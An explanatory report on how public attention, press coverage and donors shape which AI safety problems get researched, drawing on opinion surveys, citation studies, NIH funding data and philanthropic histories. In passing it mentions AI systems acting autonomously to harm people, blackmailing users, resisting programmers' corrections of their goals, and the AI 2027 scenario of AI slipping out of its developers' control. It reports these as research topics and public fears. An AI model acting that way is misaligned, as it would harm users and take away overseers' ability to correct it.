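# How public attention influences which AI safety problems get researched

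## Who chooses AI safety research topics, and what the public worries about

AI safety research is the study of how artificial intelligence systems could cause harm and how people can prevent it. The field is small, and a limited number of donors, companies, governments and training programmes fund and staff it. They all hear from a lay audience of people who read about AI safety, watch films about it, vote on it or donate to it, but don't research it. Most politicians and journalists belong to that audience too. If the audience's attention changes what researchers study, that matters because money and staff that go to one danger are, at least for a time, unavailable for another.

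Four kinds of work give a fair picture of the field. An evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do or tends to do, which people then use to judge its risks. A tester might give a model a copy of a company's computer network and record how far it gets in breaking in. Interpretability tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings: a researcher might look for a pattern of activity inside a chatbot that appears whenever it flatters a user, then suppress the pattern and see whether the flattery stops. Alignment theory deals with misalignment, which means an AI system pursuing aims that its developers or users did not intend. A theorist might take a system that earns a reward whenever a person approves of its answer, and try to prove when such training produces correct answers and when it produces merely convincing ones. Research on harm to users is closer to psychology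 or medicine. A team might follow several hundred teenagers who talk to a chatbot every day and measure whether they sleep less than similar teenagers who do not. (Some people file this work under online safety instead.)

### Who can decide what

Researchers choose their questions and methods within the limits of their jobs, and they can change jobs. Even a researcher who is free to choose any topic depends on other people for a salary, computing power and often access to a model's internals.

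Funders accept or reject proposals. They can also offer targeted funding, which is reserved for work on a named topic, but they cannot make good people apply.

AI safety researchers work mainly for AI companies, universities and non-profit research groups. These employers open and close teams, assign staff and allocate computing time. An AI company also decides whether outsiders may examine its models before release.

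Governments do both: they give grants, and they employ researchers in bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which test advanced models. They can also pass laws that require safety tests, which creates work for people who can design those tests.

The lay audience holds none of these powers directly. Its attention affects research only by moving one of the four groups.

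### How easy a threat is to explain, and how technical the work is

A threat model describes how an AI system could cause harm, including who or what acts, the steps involved, and the result. Some threat models, such as a chatbot harming a child, are accessible, meaning a person without training can understand them and retell them in a few sentences. The importance of hard-to-explain problems, by contrast, is clear only after technical study.

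A threat is accessible when people can easily understand how it would cause harm. The research needed to prevent that harm may still be as technical as any in the field.

| | Work needs little mathematics or engineering | Work is highly technical |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Accessible threat** | A chatbot harms a child. Researchers interview families and survey teenagers about their use. | Someone makes a biological weapon with a chatbot's help. Researchers try to remove the dangerous knowledge from a trained model without damaging what it can do in medicine. |
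| **Hard-to-explain problem** | Nobody has settled what evidence would justify a developer's claim that a model is safe. Researchers compare how aviation and nuclear power handle such claims. | Nobody can guarantee what a training method will produce. Researchers try to prove limits on how the resulting model can behave. |

The top right cell matters most for the public's influence. A donor frightened by the biological weapon story may end up funding difficult machine-learning research, and finding a reliable way to remove one body of knowledge from a model would probably teach researchers something about how models store knowledge in general. So more work on accessible threats is not, on its own, evidence that the field has become less technical. The same threat can also belong in both columns. Interviews may establish that chatbots harm some children, while the remedy may require a training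 method whose effects last through months of conversation.

### What the public fears

Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys of Americans' views on AI and found more negative than positive views in every one. The widest gap was in Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). When Pew asked people in June how the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel, 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose the middle option.

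General unease does not point researchers to a particular topic, though. For that they need surveys that measure each fear separately, and the largest comes from the AI developer Anthropic (2026). In November and December 2025, the polling firm YouGov showed 51,993 Americans a list of 20 possible harms, asked them to flag each one that concerned them personally, and then asked how worried they were. Job loss came first at 64%, followed by "cognitive dependency", in which people lose the ability to think for themselves, at 56%, and misinformation at 52%.

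Those percentages depend heavily on the method. Verasight's *What worries people about AI* (2026), a survey of 1,519 people in May, found that 86% were at least somewhat concerned about misinformation and 82% about job loss. The 30-point difference is probably due to the question format rather than a change in opinion over the winter, since it is easier to call oneself "somewhat concerned" on a scale than to pick a harm first from a long list. The ranking also depends on which concerns are listed. *What's scaring people about AI?* by Travis M. offered 16, and misinformation, scams and authoritarian control ranked highest.

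People worry about AI causing job loss and misinformation across most survey methods and countries. In the United States, Gallup (2026) found that 79% of respondents expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next decade. In Sweden, respondents to a survey by the think tank Futurion (2026) were most pessimistic about AI's effect on disinformation and unemployment.

The public worries about AI systems acting on their own, but tends to worry more about people using AI to do harm. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a September poll, found 73% very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), from the same month, found most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. But when asked to choose, 52% of Quinnipiac's respondents were more concerned about humans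 using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. Anthropic's respondents also cited criminal use, surveillance and terrorism more often than AI "going rogue".

Extinction ranked even lower in a different kind of forced-choice survey. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) wanted to know which messages would make people sign a petition or contact a representative. In October 2025 they showed each of 1,063 Americans 15 sets of four messages, drawn at random from 18, and asked which message in each set was the most compelling and which was the least. Messages about jobs scored highest, those about children also did well, those about weapons of mass destruction had a modest effect, and those about extinction came last. The paper argues for campaigning on jobs and children, and two of its authors had a stake in the question because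 they work for the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to engage the public on AI risk. The method is still sensible for measuring priorities, since respondents can't rate everything as important.

Before people act on a threat, it may need to feel relevant to their everyday lives as well as be easy to explain. "AI could kill everyone" is very easy to retell, and decades of films have made it familiar. Most people say it concerns them, but as of late 2025 it had done little to move them to act.

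Concern also differs from attention, because people can report concern when a pollster raises a subject without thinking about it otherwise. In June 2025 Seismic surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland), and AI ranked below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. Concern was widespread by September 2026, though. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported that 64% of 2,140 American adults thought AI was developing too quickly, and about eight in ten wanted the government to make human control of AI a priority. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported that 53% of Democrats call the risks very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans.

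### What specialists fear

Experts disagree about which AI risks are most concerning. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 AI experts to assess 24 risks in late 2025. They used three rounds of the Delphi method, in which experts give ratings anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their ratings. When asked which three kinds of risk concerned them most over the next five years, 26.8% of the experts named weapons and cyberattacks, 23.5% the centralisation of power and 22.1% disinformation and influence. Claims that "experts" rank one AI risk first therefore describe the view of a plurality, not a majority.

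The panel also judged severity, on average giving weapons and cyberattacks a 21% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if nobody took further precautions. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm to society, so a single very expensive cyberattack could qualify without killing anyone.

AI researchers as a whole seem calmer. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) describes a University College London survey of more than 4,000 of them, done partly to check whether the public debate represents their opinions. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam answers, "Our survey suggests not". An older survey suggests that researchers can be unconcerned and still see some risk. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked researchers how likely AI advances were to cause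 human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Among the 1,321 who answered that version of the question, the median was 5%, which some people would find alarming, and the mean was 16.2% (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026).

National security specialists seem more worried. In the survey reported in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), most respondents put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate for global AI leadership. The sample was small, as the title of Mauro's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* indicates. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, supported the work.

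The public and experts share more worries than the common picture of a public worried about jobs and experts worried about doom suggests. Misinformation is near the top for both the public and the Delphi panel, and the panel saw a chance of catastrophe above 10% from inequality and unemployment even with practical precautions in place. The public and experts differ more clearly in overall mood. Eileen Yam, who directs research on science and society at Pew, described the centre's surveys in a September 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin; the published summary calls the difference between a wary public and optimistic AI experts "night and day".

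In the Delphi study, overreliance on AI, which is closely related to the public's "cognitive dependency", ranked eighth when all the experts named their top concerns. It ranked twentieth on severity, which only experts in the relevant area rated. Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may give more weight to risks outside their own field when those risks are salient, though they add that experts may also have been considering harms that the severity scale missed. If salience explains the difference, experts judge risks outside their field partly as laypeople do.

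### The case of biological weapons

AI-assisted biological weapons are the usual example of a danger that specialists see and the public misses. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives two reasons for the specialists' worry. A pathogen copies itself, so a small release can grow. Attack is also far cheaper than defence, since developing a new virus might cost around $100,000 and a vaccine against it more than $1 billion. The review also reports a late 2024 assessment that AI models did not meaningfully add to the risk beyond what people could already find online, but warns against assuming the same of later systems. The Delphi ranking is only weak evidence that specialists rate the danger highly, because its top category combines biological weapons with malware, autonomous weapons, nuclear weapons and more.

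The evidence of public indifference came from Seismic's five-country survey. Respondents expected AI to improve "biosecurity and pandemic prevention" more than any other area, and they rated the subject as one of the least pressing problems of the day. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the phrase covers both faster pandemic vaccines and protection against deliberate attack, and respondents could be hopeful about vaccines while still worrying about weapons.

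In September 2025, Demand Progress' *AI Safety Toplines* (2025) found that 63% of 2,000 adults answered yes when asked whether AI could soon be used in dangerous ways. But the question, from an advocacy group, was leading because it gave biological, chemical and nuclear weapons and the blackmailing of users as examples. Anthropic's list gives a better idea of priorities, and terrorism ranked above rogue AI on it but outside the five most common fears. None of these figures isolates biological weapons, but most Americans probably accept the threat once someone names it and don't count it among their main worries.

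### From attention to topics, and the rival explanation

In late August 2025, newspapers reported on suicides involving chatbots, including that of a teenager, Adam Raine. Trippenbach and colleagues found that online searches for "AI regulation" then rose, after staying near zero through years of warnings about extinction. This kind of attention may go on to influence research. Some readers give money to a safety group, and some students apply for a research programme. Voters write to legislators, who demand tests or fund them. Customers, journalists and lawyers put pressure on the company that makes the chatbot. If any of this pressure is strong enough, a funder, an employer or a government changes what it supports, and somebody begins a study of teenagers and chatbots that would not otherwise have existed. Newspapers report its findings, which can start the process again.

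Trippenbach and colleagues argue that public attention can influence research through politics, because attention to everyday harms creates "policy demand". The search data show only that people are looking for information, which may not lead to a law, a grant or an experiment. Donations, for instance, change little if no qualified researcher wants to do the work.

Even a close match between public attention and research topics would not prove that the attention caused the research. Suppose that studies of teenagers and chatbots multiplied in the year after those stories. Chatbots had also become more fluent and far more widely used by then, and a psychologist could have noticed that without reading the news. A change in AI systems may alarm the public and give researchers something new to study, without either group influencing the other. Research can also influence public attention. Quinnipiac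 conducted its poll after a series of warnings about rogue AI agents, and when such warnings come from researchers, research is directing what the public notices.

The most useful cases are therefore those in which public attention changes without a change in the technology, or the reverse. A bestselling book can raise attention without altering any AI system, and a new capability can appear with little press coverage. Records of decisions also help, such as a call for proposals that cites a public hearing or a researcher's account of why she changed subject.

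The influence of public attention on research is easier to test in medicine than in AI safety. Statisticians can measure the harm a disease does to a population, and for most diseases that figure changes slowly, so when research funding jumps just after a patients' campaign, a sudden worsening of the disease is rarely the explanation. AI safety has no comparable measure. The catastrophe probabilities in the Delphi study are averages of experts' beliefs, which news coverage can also influence.

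## How press coverage reaches scientists, and what it costs them to change topic

Scientists read the news, so press coverage could influence their research without first influencing donors or governments. The best-known test of this idea comes from medicine and relies on a newspaper strike.

### The strike of 1978

David Phillips, a sociologist at the University of California, San Diego, and three colleagues tested whether coverage in The New York Times led scientists to cite a medical paper more often. They took New England Journal of Medicine articles from 1979 that the Times had covered, and compared each with articles of the same category, in the same issue, that the Times had not covered. The covered articles received 73% more citations in the first year after publication, and significantly more in each of the ten years that Phillips checked (UCSD, 1991).

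That gap may exist because coverage brought the articles to scientists' notice, or because the Times's reporters picked out important articles that scientists would have cited anyway.

The strike let Phillips separate the effect of publicity from the reporters' judgement in choosing articles. From August to November 1978 the Times sold no papers, but its staff kept choosing stories and printing a reduced edition for the record. Reporters had selected the journal articles in that edition, but the articles got no publicity. If good judgement explained the gap in citations, these articles should also have been cited more than the ones the staff passed over. They weren't, so Phillips concluded that the publicity itself was increasing citations.

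UCSD announced that this "disproves" the rival explanation, but that is too strong, because three months of one journal yield few articles and a modest advantage could easily be missed. *How open science helps researchers succeed*, a 2016 review, calls the study "small" and the general evidence that news coverage raises citations "tentative". The 73% also dates from a time when a doctor might first hear of a new finding from a newspaper. AI researchers now have many faster ways to hear of one, so there is little reason to expect the same figure for them.

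Vincent Kiernan (2003) found that newspaper coverage in general was associated with more citations, but that coverage in the Times had no separate effect. This may be compatible with Phillips's result. Phillips himself thought that many other news outlets followed the Times when choosing stories. If so, the strike probably reduced the articles' coverage elsewhere too, and he measured the effect of press coverage as a whole. But Kiernan had no strike to use as a comparison, so his correlation could again reflect reporters' skill at spotting important work.

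Most later studies have the same weakness, because they cannot fully separate the effect of coverage from the appeal of the papers covered. *How do the media report cancer research?*, a 2008 study of the BBC's website, looked for a similar effect and acknowledged that without a strike it is hard to know how many citations a paper would have received unreported. *Effective communications strategies to increase the impact of environmental health research* found that, among 273 papers, those with a press release had a citation rate two-thirds higher than the rest. But press officers presumably promote the papers they expect to matter. Anderson, Odom and colleagues (2020), in *A case study exploring associations between popular media attention of scientific research*, took account of the reputations of the scientists and journals behind about 800 papers. That helps, but two papers by the same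 scientist in the same journal can still differ greatly in how much they interest reporters and other scientists.

Reporters don't seem to choose the most rigorous studies. *Media Coverage of Medical Journals* (2014) compared studies covered by newspapers with studies published in leading medical journals. Newspapers covered fewer randomised trials, which assign treatments by chance, and more observational studies, which only record what happens to people. Among the observational studies, they favoured smaller ones. This makes it a little less likely that coverage is just a marker of quality. If coverage does raise citations, some of the extra citations go to weaker research.

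### Citations are not topics

Even if the 73% is entirely due to publicity, it doesn't show that any scientist changed what she was working on. Someone who reads about a study in the press may cite it in the introduction to a paper she would have written anyway. Adding the citation takes one sentence, while moving to a new topic can take years. Similarly, an interpretability researcher who reads about a teenager's suicide could mention chatbots and children in an opening paragraph and continue the same experiments.

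Studying how scientists change topic requires a case where someone tried to get them to switch and recorded who did. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, has done this for decades.

### The price of a small move

Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, used NIH records to estimate how much money it takes to change the direction of a scientist's work. In the NIH's open competitions, scientists can propose almost any topic. The NIH also targets some funding by calling for applications on a stated subject and setting money aside for them.

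Public alarm can influence the calls. NIH staff told Myers that some calls have political origins, including "soft earmarks", which are non-binding requests from Congress for research on a named disease. After the Zika outbreak of 2016, Congress asked for work on the virus, and NIH included a Zika vaccine in a call that also covered a long list of other viruses and drug-resistant bacteria. Staff rarely write a call for a single topic, so much of Congress's focus on one disease is lost before scientists read the call.

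Myers reasons that if changing topic cost scientists nothing, they would apply to any targeted call that offered better odds or bigger grants than the open competitions until the advantage disappeared. If the advantage persists, something must be keeping scientists out, and the size of the advantage indicates what changing topic would cost them. The first-year value of targeted grants was about 9% higher than that of open grants in the same research area and year, and about 22% higher when Myers compared grants won by the same scientist.

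He then modelled the decision to apply. An algorithm compared the text of each call with each scientist's earlier publications and gave the pair a similarity score, which was high when both often used the same rare terms. This produced about 20 million pairs of a scientist and a call. Applications were rare, at roughly one for every 1,800 pairs. In simplified form, the model is:

chance of applying = α + σ × similarity + φ × money on offer + δ × expected rivals

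Here σ is the pull of familiar work, φ is the pull of money, and δ, which is negative, is the deterrent effect of competition. The model includes δ because larger sums attract more scientists, and the prospect of competition puts people off. Leaving it out would underestimate the pull of money. Myers therefore used the similarity scores and the sums on offer to predict how many rivals each scientist would expect. In one version of the model, this correction raised the estimated pull of money by about 70%.

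Dividing φ by σ gives how much familiarity a scientist will give up for more money. Myers (2024) put this ratio at about 0.1 in percentage terms in the lecture slides *The Economics of Science*. If expected funding (the size of a grant multiplied by the chance of winning it) rises by 10%, the work moves by about 1% on the similarity scale.

Moving one standard deviation on that scale takes about four times the expected funding. The paper's 2018 draft put this at an extra $1 million per year, according to the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018). The published abstract gives no dollar figure, only "a substantial amount of funding".

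One standard deviation is a short distance. Myers gives the example of a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. If she tests a dengue vaccine in the same kind of monkey next, she stays closer to her old work than most scientists do when they start a new project. If she tests a vaccine against the monkey relative of HIV, again in rhesus monkeys, she moves an average distance. The two projects would sound like the same job to most people outside virology, but moving her from the first to the second takes the fourfold increase.

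Part of the cost of changing topic is equipment, since a single piece of laboratory apparatus routinely costs more than $100,000. Specialists also know less outside their speciality and may not enjoy working there, and their past work limits the ideas that occur to them.

Despite paying only 9% or 22% extra, the NIH fills its calls, probably largely by attracting scientists who already work on similar subjects. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that, in Myers's data, being in the top 1% for similarity to a call had roughly 100 times as much effect on whether a scientist applied as being at the 80th percentile. Money mattered much less than similarity.

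The estimate may overstate the cost of moving. NIH staff told Myers that they often use calls to fill gaps in what they fund, and these gaps tend to be topics that scientists don't much like. Some of the extra money may therefore compensate scientists for the topic rather than the move. A topic that the public has just noticed might be more attractive, so scientists might need less money to move to it. But Myers cautions that the NIH ran these calls on a limited scale. A much larger programme would run out of scientists who work on similar topics and have to pay more to attract others from less related ones.

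### What the money bought

Targeted funding changed what its winners worked on, and Myers found that they kept to the new direction afterwards. They also published at least as much as winners of open grants. In the 2018 draft, Myers judged the costs and benefits of the two kinds of funding "quite similar". By 2020, Myers thought the extra cost of targeted research "may be more than offset" because the scientists applying for it were more productive.

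This result is more encouraging for targeted funding than the fourfold figure suggests, although it rests mostly on counts of papers. Myers found no reliable difference between targeted and open grants in the standing of the journals that published the papers. Neither measure shows whether the NIH picked the right subjects, since a funder that chose an unimportant topic because of a public panic could get just as many papers for its money.

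The dollar figure doesn't apply to AI safety, where researchers work mostly with computers and models that they can use for a new question without buying a new laboratory. Their skills are less flexible than their equipment. Someone who tests whether a chatbot can help make a biological weapon could probably learn to test its hacking ability within a few months, with some help from a security expert. Learning to prove mathematically what a training method guarantees would take much longer, and more money would not speed it up much.

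### Who is likely to move

If changing topics is hard for scientists, public attention should have the most effect on students choosing their first topic, who have no specialised knowledge to abandon and no reputation in another subject. The effect should therefore appear first in what new researchers choose to study, which depends on how the field recruits them.

Researchers tend to do less well when they move away from their earlier work. *The pivot penalty in research* (2025) measured how far scientists and inventors moved, across tens of millions of papers and patents. Those who moved further had less success in getting published, and their inventions did less well in the market. The penalty applied at every career stage. It also applied to researchers who turned to COVID-19 during the pandemic, even though few people could have doubted that the topic mattered.

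Young researchers may even have more to lose than older ones by changing topic. *Scientific rewards for biomedical specialization are large and persistent* (2022) found that when a researcher's specialisation rose by one standard deviation, each of her papers had about 26% more impact, measured in citations. The benefit shrank over a career but never disappeared. *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* (2019) found that the most productive scientists switched topics less than average in the first 12 years of their careers and more than average later. This may not mean that switching harms young scientists, since a failing project could lead a scientist both to publish little and to try something else. But a researcher three years into a first topic is probably a poor target for anyone hoping to redirect the field, and an established one with a secure job may be a better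 target than Myers's average suggests.

Scientists can probably change how they describe their research more easily than they can change the research itself. Someone who studies why chatbots flatter their users can rewrite a grant application in an afternoon to present the same project as protecting children, fighting misinformation or preventing misalignment, and each description may be honest. When a subject becomes popular with the public or with funders, the number of papers and proposals that mention it will therefore tend to rise faster than the amount of work on it, as happened when Alzheimer's researchers relabelled their grants. Measuring the public's influence on AI safety therefore requires looking at the experiments as well as the titles.

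Established researchers might still shift their work slightly towards what people around them are talking about. *Navigating public AI x-risk hype while pursuing technical solutions*, a 2023 essay by an alignment researcher on the forum LessWrong, describes how this could happen ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). Public interest in the danger had just risen sharply, and the writer expected researchers to read more about it in the press and discuss it more with family and friends. They might then choose problems that could soon hurt people they knew, such as a new AI system manipulating their friends. They might also take up a problem because a public figure they admired thought it important, hoping to impress that person and make a name for themselves.

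The writer also saw some benefits. Public debate might contain real insights, and researchers need to know whether AI companies would ever adopt their solutions. Even so, the writer planned to read less mainstream AI news and spend more time on the Alignment Forum, a more technical site.

The essay is one person's testimony. It lists ways attention might influence a researcher but does not describe any project that someone started or dropped because of it. Someone who notices this influence and changes what they read to avoid it is also likely to be harder to sway than a colleague who has never thought about it.

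## How popular books, essays and videos affect donations

A donor who reads a popular book about AI may change research faster than a scientist who reads it, because the donor can pay other people to do the work. How much popular works influence research this way depends on who the donors are and what persuades them.

### Who gives

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, gives far more to AI safety than any other organisation. It finds and investigates projects, then recommends to wealthy donors which ones to fund. Its main source of money is Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (lukeprog, 2026), a forum post from May, Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient, expected it to move about $1 billion of Good Ventures' money into AI grants during 2026.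 Older figures come from *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a guide by 80,000 Hours, a careers charity whose main funder is Coefficient. The totals are easy to confuse because they count different things.

| Amount | Period | What it counts | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| About $9 million | 2017 | Gifts from all donors for AI safety | 80,000 Hours |
| Over $400 million | 2025 | Gifts from Coefficient alone | 80,000 Hours |
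| About $1 billion | 2026 (forecast) | Good Ventures' money for AI, leaving out the other donors whom Coefficient advises | Muehlhauser |
| Under $5 billion | All years to mid-2026 | A best guess at all philanthropic money for AI safety | 80,000 Hours |

None of these totals measures research alone. Coefficient's AI grants also pay for think tanks, training courses and public data. The totals also leave out government grants and the salaries that AI companies pay their own safety researchers.

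Other donors are much smaller. Longview Philanthropy, which also advises rich donors, directed over $60 million in 2025. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly gives away Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn's money, recommended about $34 million for 89 organisations that year, about 86% of it for AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025). Nobody seems to have published a total for small donors.

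### Why a few readers can matter so much

Because there are so few large donors, the public has little direct say in what gets funded. Coefficient doesn't need thousands of people to like a project, so it can pay for a proof that almost none of them would understand. It has also moved further from public taste by relying less on applications. Muehlhauser writes that staff increasingly decide what the field lacks and then look for someone to found an organisation to supply it.

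When a small group of donors provides most of the money, their individual tastes don't average out. An essay that captivates Moskovitz could get a new line of research funded within months, whereas captivating one small donor in a thousand would change very little. 80,000 Hours tells would-be grantmakers that the donors they advise usually know less about the field than staff do, and care more about whether a grant excites them personally. Staff can be influenced too. In AI safety, they rely mostly on rules of thumb, gut feeling, the results of similar grants and conversations with colleagues, and they find some of the people they fund through reading.

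A large funder can also make mistakes that have nothing to do with public attention. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), Coefficient Giving admitted that it had been slow to see that more capable AI made technical safety research more worthwhile. It was by then "playing catch-up", and was glad that a smaller fund had already been supporting such work.

More donations wouldn't automatically buy more research, because Coefficient is short of staff to give the money away. Muehlhauser says that when it hires one grantmaker fewer, millions of dollars usually go unspent for another year. The blogger Scott Alexander, who sometimes helps choose the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants, was sceptical and named five organisations that he thought could make good use of an extra $10 million. Muehlhauser replied that some groups have funding gaps because they are trying to depend less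 on Coefficient, and money from other sources is scarcer.

Many of Coefficient's grantees want less than half of their income to come from Good Ventures, so Coefficient estimates that a dollar from another donor can allow Good Ventures to give roughly one more. A popular book that brings in new donors could therefore raise more money than those donors give.

### The grants of 2015

In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which argued that people might be unable to control machines much more intelligent than themselves. That August Elon Musk recommended the book to his Twitter followers, and five months later he gave $10 million for research on AI safety. The book may have influenced his donation, but the timing alone doesn't show that it did.

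Musk gave a different reason for his $10 million donation. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) held a conference in Puerto Rico and issued an open letter calling for research to keep AI "robust and beneficial". The signatories included research leaders from Facebook, IBM and Microsoft and the founders of DeepMind. *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (Siegel, 2015) reproduces the announcement of the gift, in which Musk said, "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". He said he agreed with them and was therefore committing the money.

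The book may still have mattered. FLI, which put out the announcement, had an interest in crediting its own letter. Musk had also been interested in the subject before he saw the letter. When the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge reported the gift, it described him as one of its advisers (CSER, 2015). Perhaps the book strengthened a worry Musk already had, and the letter persuaded him that respected scientists would put his money to use, but nobody can say what he would have given without either.

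The book had less influence on which research the money funded. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) issued a list of research priorities with its call for proposals, and its *FLI 2015 Annual Report* (2016) describes that list as the basis of the grant programme. About 300 teams applied for a total of about $100 million, according to FLI's *AI grant results* (2015). Expert reviewers invited roughly the strongest quarter to write full proposals, and a panel met in late June to choose among those proposals.

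Open Philanthropy followed the process closely and added $1,186,000 because it thought good proposals would otherwise go unfunded. One of its technical advisers, Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, sat on the review panel. Coefficient Giving's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) reports that Amodei argued for sending 11 proposals to the second round. Ten went through, probably because of his support, and four of those won grants. Amodei may therefore have been responsible for the funding of about a tenth of the 37 projects.

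Much of the winning work was highly technical. The Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* describes a plan to build simple mathematical models of an AI system that would not resist its programmers' attempts to correct its goals. Another project dealt with AI systems that modify themselves. Such a system should make a change only if it can show that the modified version will be safe, and it might try to show this by proving that whatever the new version proves safe really is safe. But Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that no sufficiently strong and consistent proof system can prove its own consistency, and an inconsistent system could "prove" any action safe. Mathematicians had worked out some partial workarounds on paper, and the team wanted to build software that used them.

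The Future of Life Institute's July announcement of the grant winners, *$11M AI safety research program launched*, also lists work on more accessible threats, including AI-driven weapons and the economic effects of AI. Thomas Dietterich, then president of the main association of AI researchers, won a grant to design systems that detect situations their designers did not foresee, and then act cautiously or ask a person for help. *Terminator Genisys* opened that week, and the institute's president, Max Tegmark, complained that the Terminator scenario "distracts from the real issues".

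The panel recommended $1.5 million for a research centre under Bostrom, more than a fifth of the roughly $7 million that FLI planned to award. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) put the grant at £1 million, for policy and technical research at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute and at CSER. If *Superintelligence* helped to attract the programme's funding, it helped to fund its author's own research centre. However, Bostrom already ran a research institute and might have won a grant without writing a popular book.

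The programme's rules may also have affected the topics. FLI advised finalists that proposals for less than $100,000 had a better chance. Open Philanthropy suspected that such small budgets had put off some strong applicants, and that this might partly explain why so little of the winning work involved deep learning, the technique behind today's chatbots.

In its 2017 review, Coefficient identified nine promising projects that probably would not have gone ahead without the programme. Another eight grants went to people or groups in effective altruism (a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good), who would probably have done something similar anyway. Coefficient had also become more worried about researchers relabelling their existing plans as safety work.

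*Superintelligence* therefore probably helped fund technical research, including some that few of its readers could have understood. But it mainly affected how much money was available, and experts then chose most of the topics. A single reader's donation could also make up a larger share of the field's funding then. Musk's $10 million, though spread over several years, was more than all donors gave to AI safety in 2017, and it would be about 1% of the AI grants that Coefficient expected to make in 2026.

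### Donations after *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Small donors were giving to AI safety in 2015 too. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, raised $631,957 from 263 people that summer, according to its director at the time, Nate Soares (2015). It was MIRI's biggest fundraiser up to then. Whether or not Bostrom's book had prompted them to give, these donors were also paying for hard-to-explain research, on the mathematics of controlling very capable AI.

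Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, published the bestseller *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. In December, MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years, with a target of $6 million. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that about 350 donors gave $1.8 million and the Survival and Flourishing Fund added $1.6 million in matching money. The 195 new donors gave about $685,000, or 38% of the $1.8 million.

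That sum is probably close to the most that the book could have raised from new small donors in December, and the true figure may be much lower. MIRI had not held a fundraiser since 2019, and AI had improved enormously since then, so some of the 195 might have given without the book. The matching offer also encouraged people to give. The book may also have prompted some of the 155 returning donors to give more, but there is no way to tell without a fundraiser in 2023 or 2024 for comparison.

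In January 2026, an anonymous donor offered $2.9 million to complete the fundraising goal, and Moskovitz gave $10 million shortly afterwards. Together they gave about seven times as much as the 350 donors had in December. MIRI did not say whether the book had influenced either of them. If the book persuaded Moskovitz, it raised far more money through him than through all the new small donors combined.

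Little of this money is likely to pay for technical research. MIRI (2025) explains that such research was its main focus until about 2022, and that it has since turned to "raising an alarm" about the race to build superintelligent AI. A reader's donation to MIRI would have helped pay for mathematics in 2015 but mostly for public warnings by 2025.

No comparable donation figures seem to be public for *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from April 2025 in which AI companies automate their own research and may lose control of the resulting AI. 80,000 Hours lists the scenario among influential projects that rely on philanthropy, so in this case the donations came before the publicity.

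Some critics think donors create public concern about AI. Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, had called public distrust of AI manufactured. He cited Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of technology culture, who traced more than $1 billion for studying or reducing existential risk from AI to a few donors, including Moskovitz and Tallinn. That sum includes research as well as campaigning, but donors do pay for some of the best-known warnings about extinction. However, the surveys don't fit this charge well. Americans find messages about extinction less compelling than messages about jobs, so if donors set out to make the public afraid of extinction, they have had limited success.

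### Money from the AI companies

Donations to AI safety may soon grow very quickly for a reason unrelated to books. Many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI own shares that would be easier to sell once the companies are on the stock market, and they could donate the proceeds. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported a projection by Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, that AI wealth would add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. The projection depended on both companies completing their planned listings, which they had not done by early September. 80,000 Hours cites a range of $37 billion to $100 billion a year from Anthropic's staff and the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI.

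Both forecasts cover donations to all causes. But hundreds of people at the two companies care about AI safety, and a few per cent of $40 billion would be more than Coefficient planned to give for AI in 2026.

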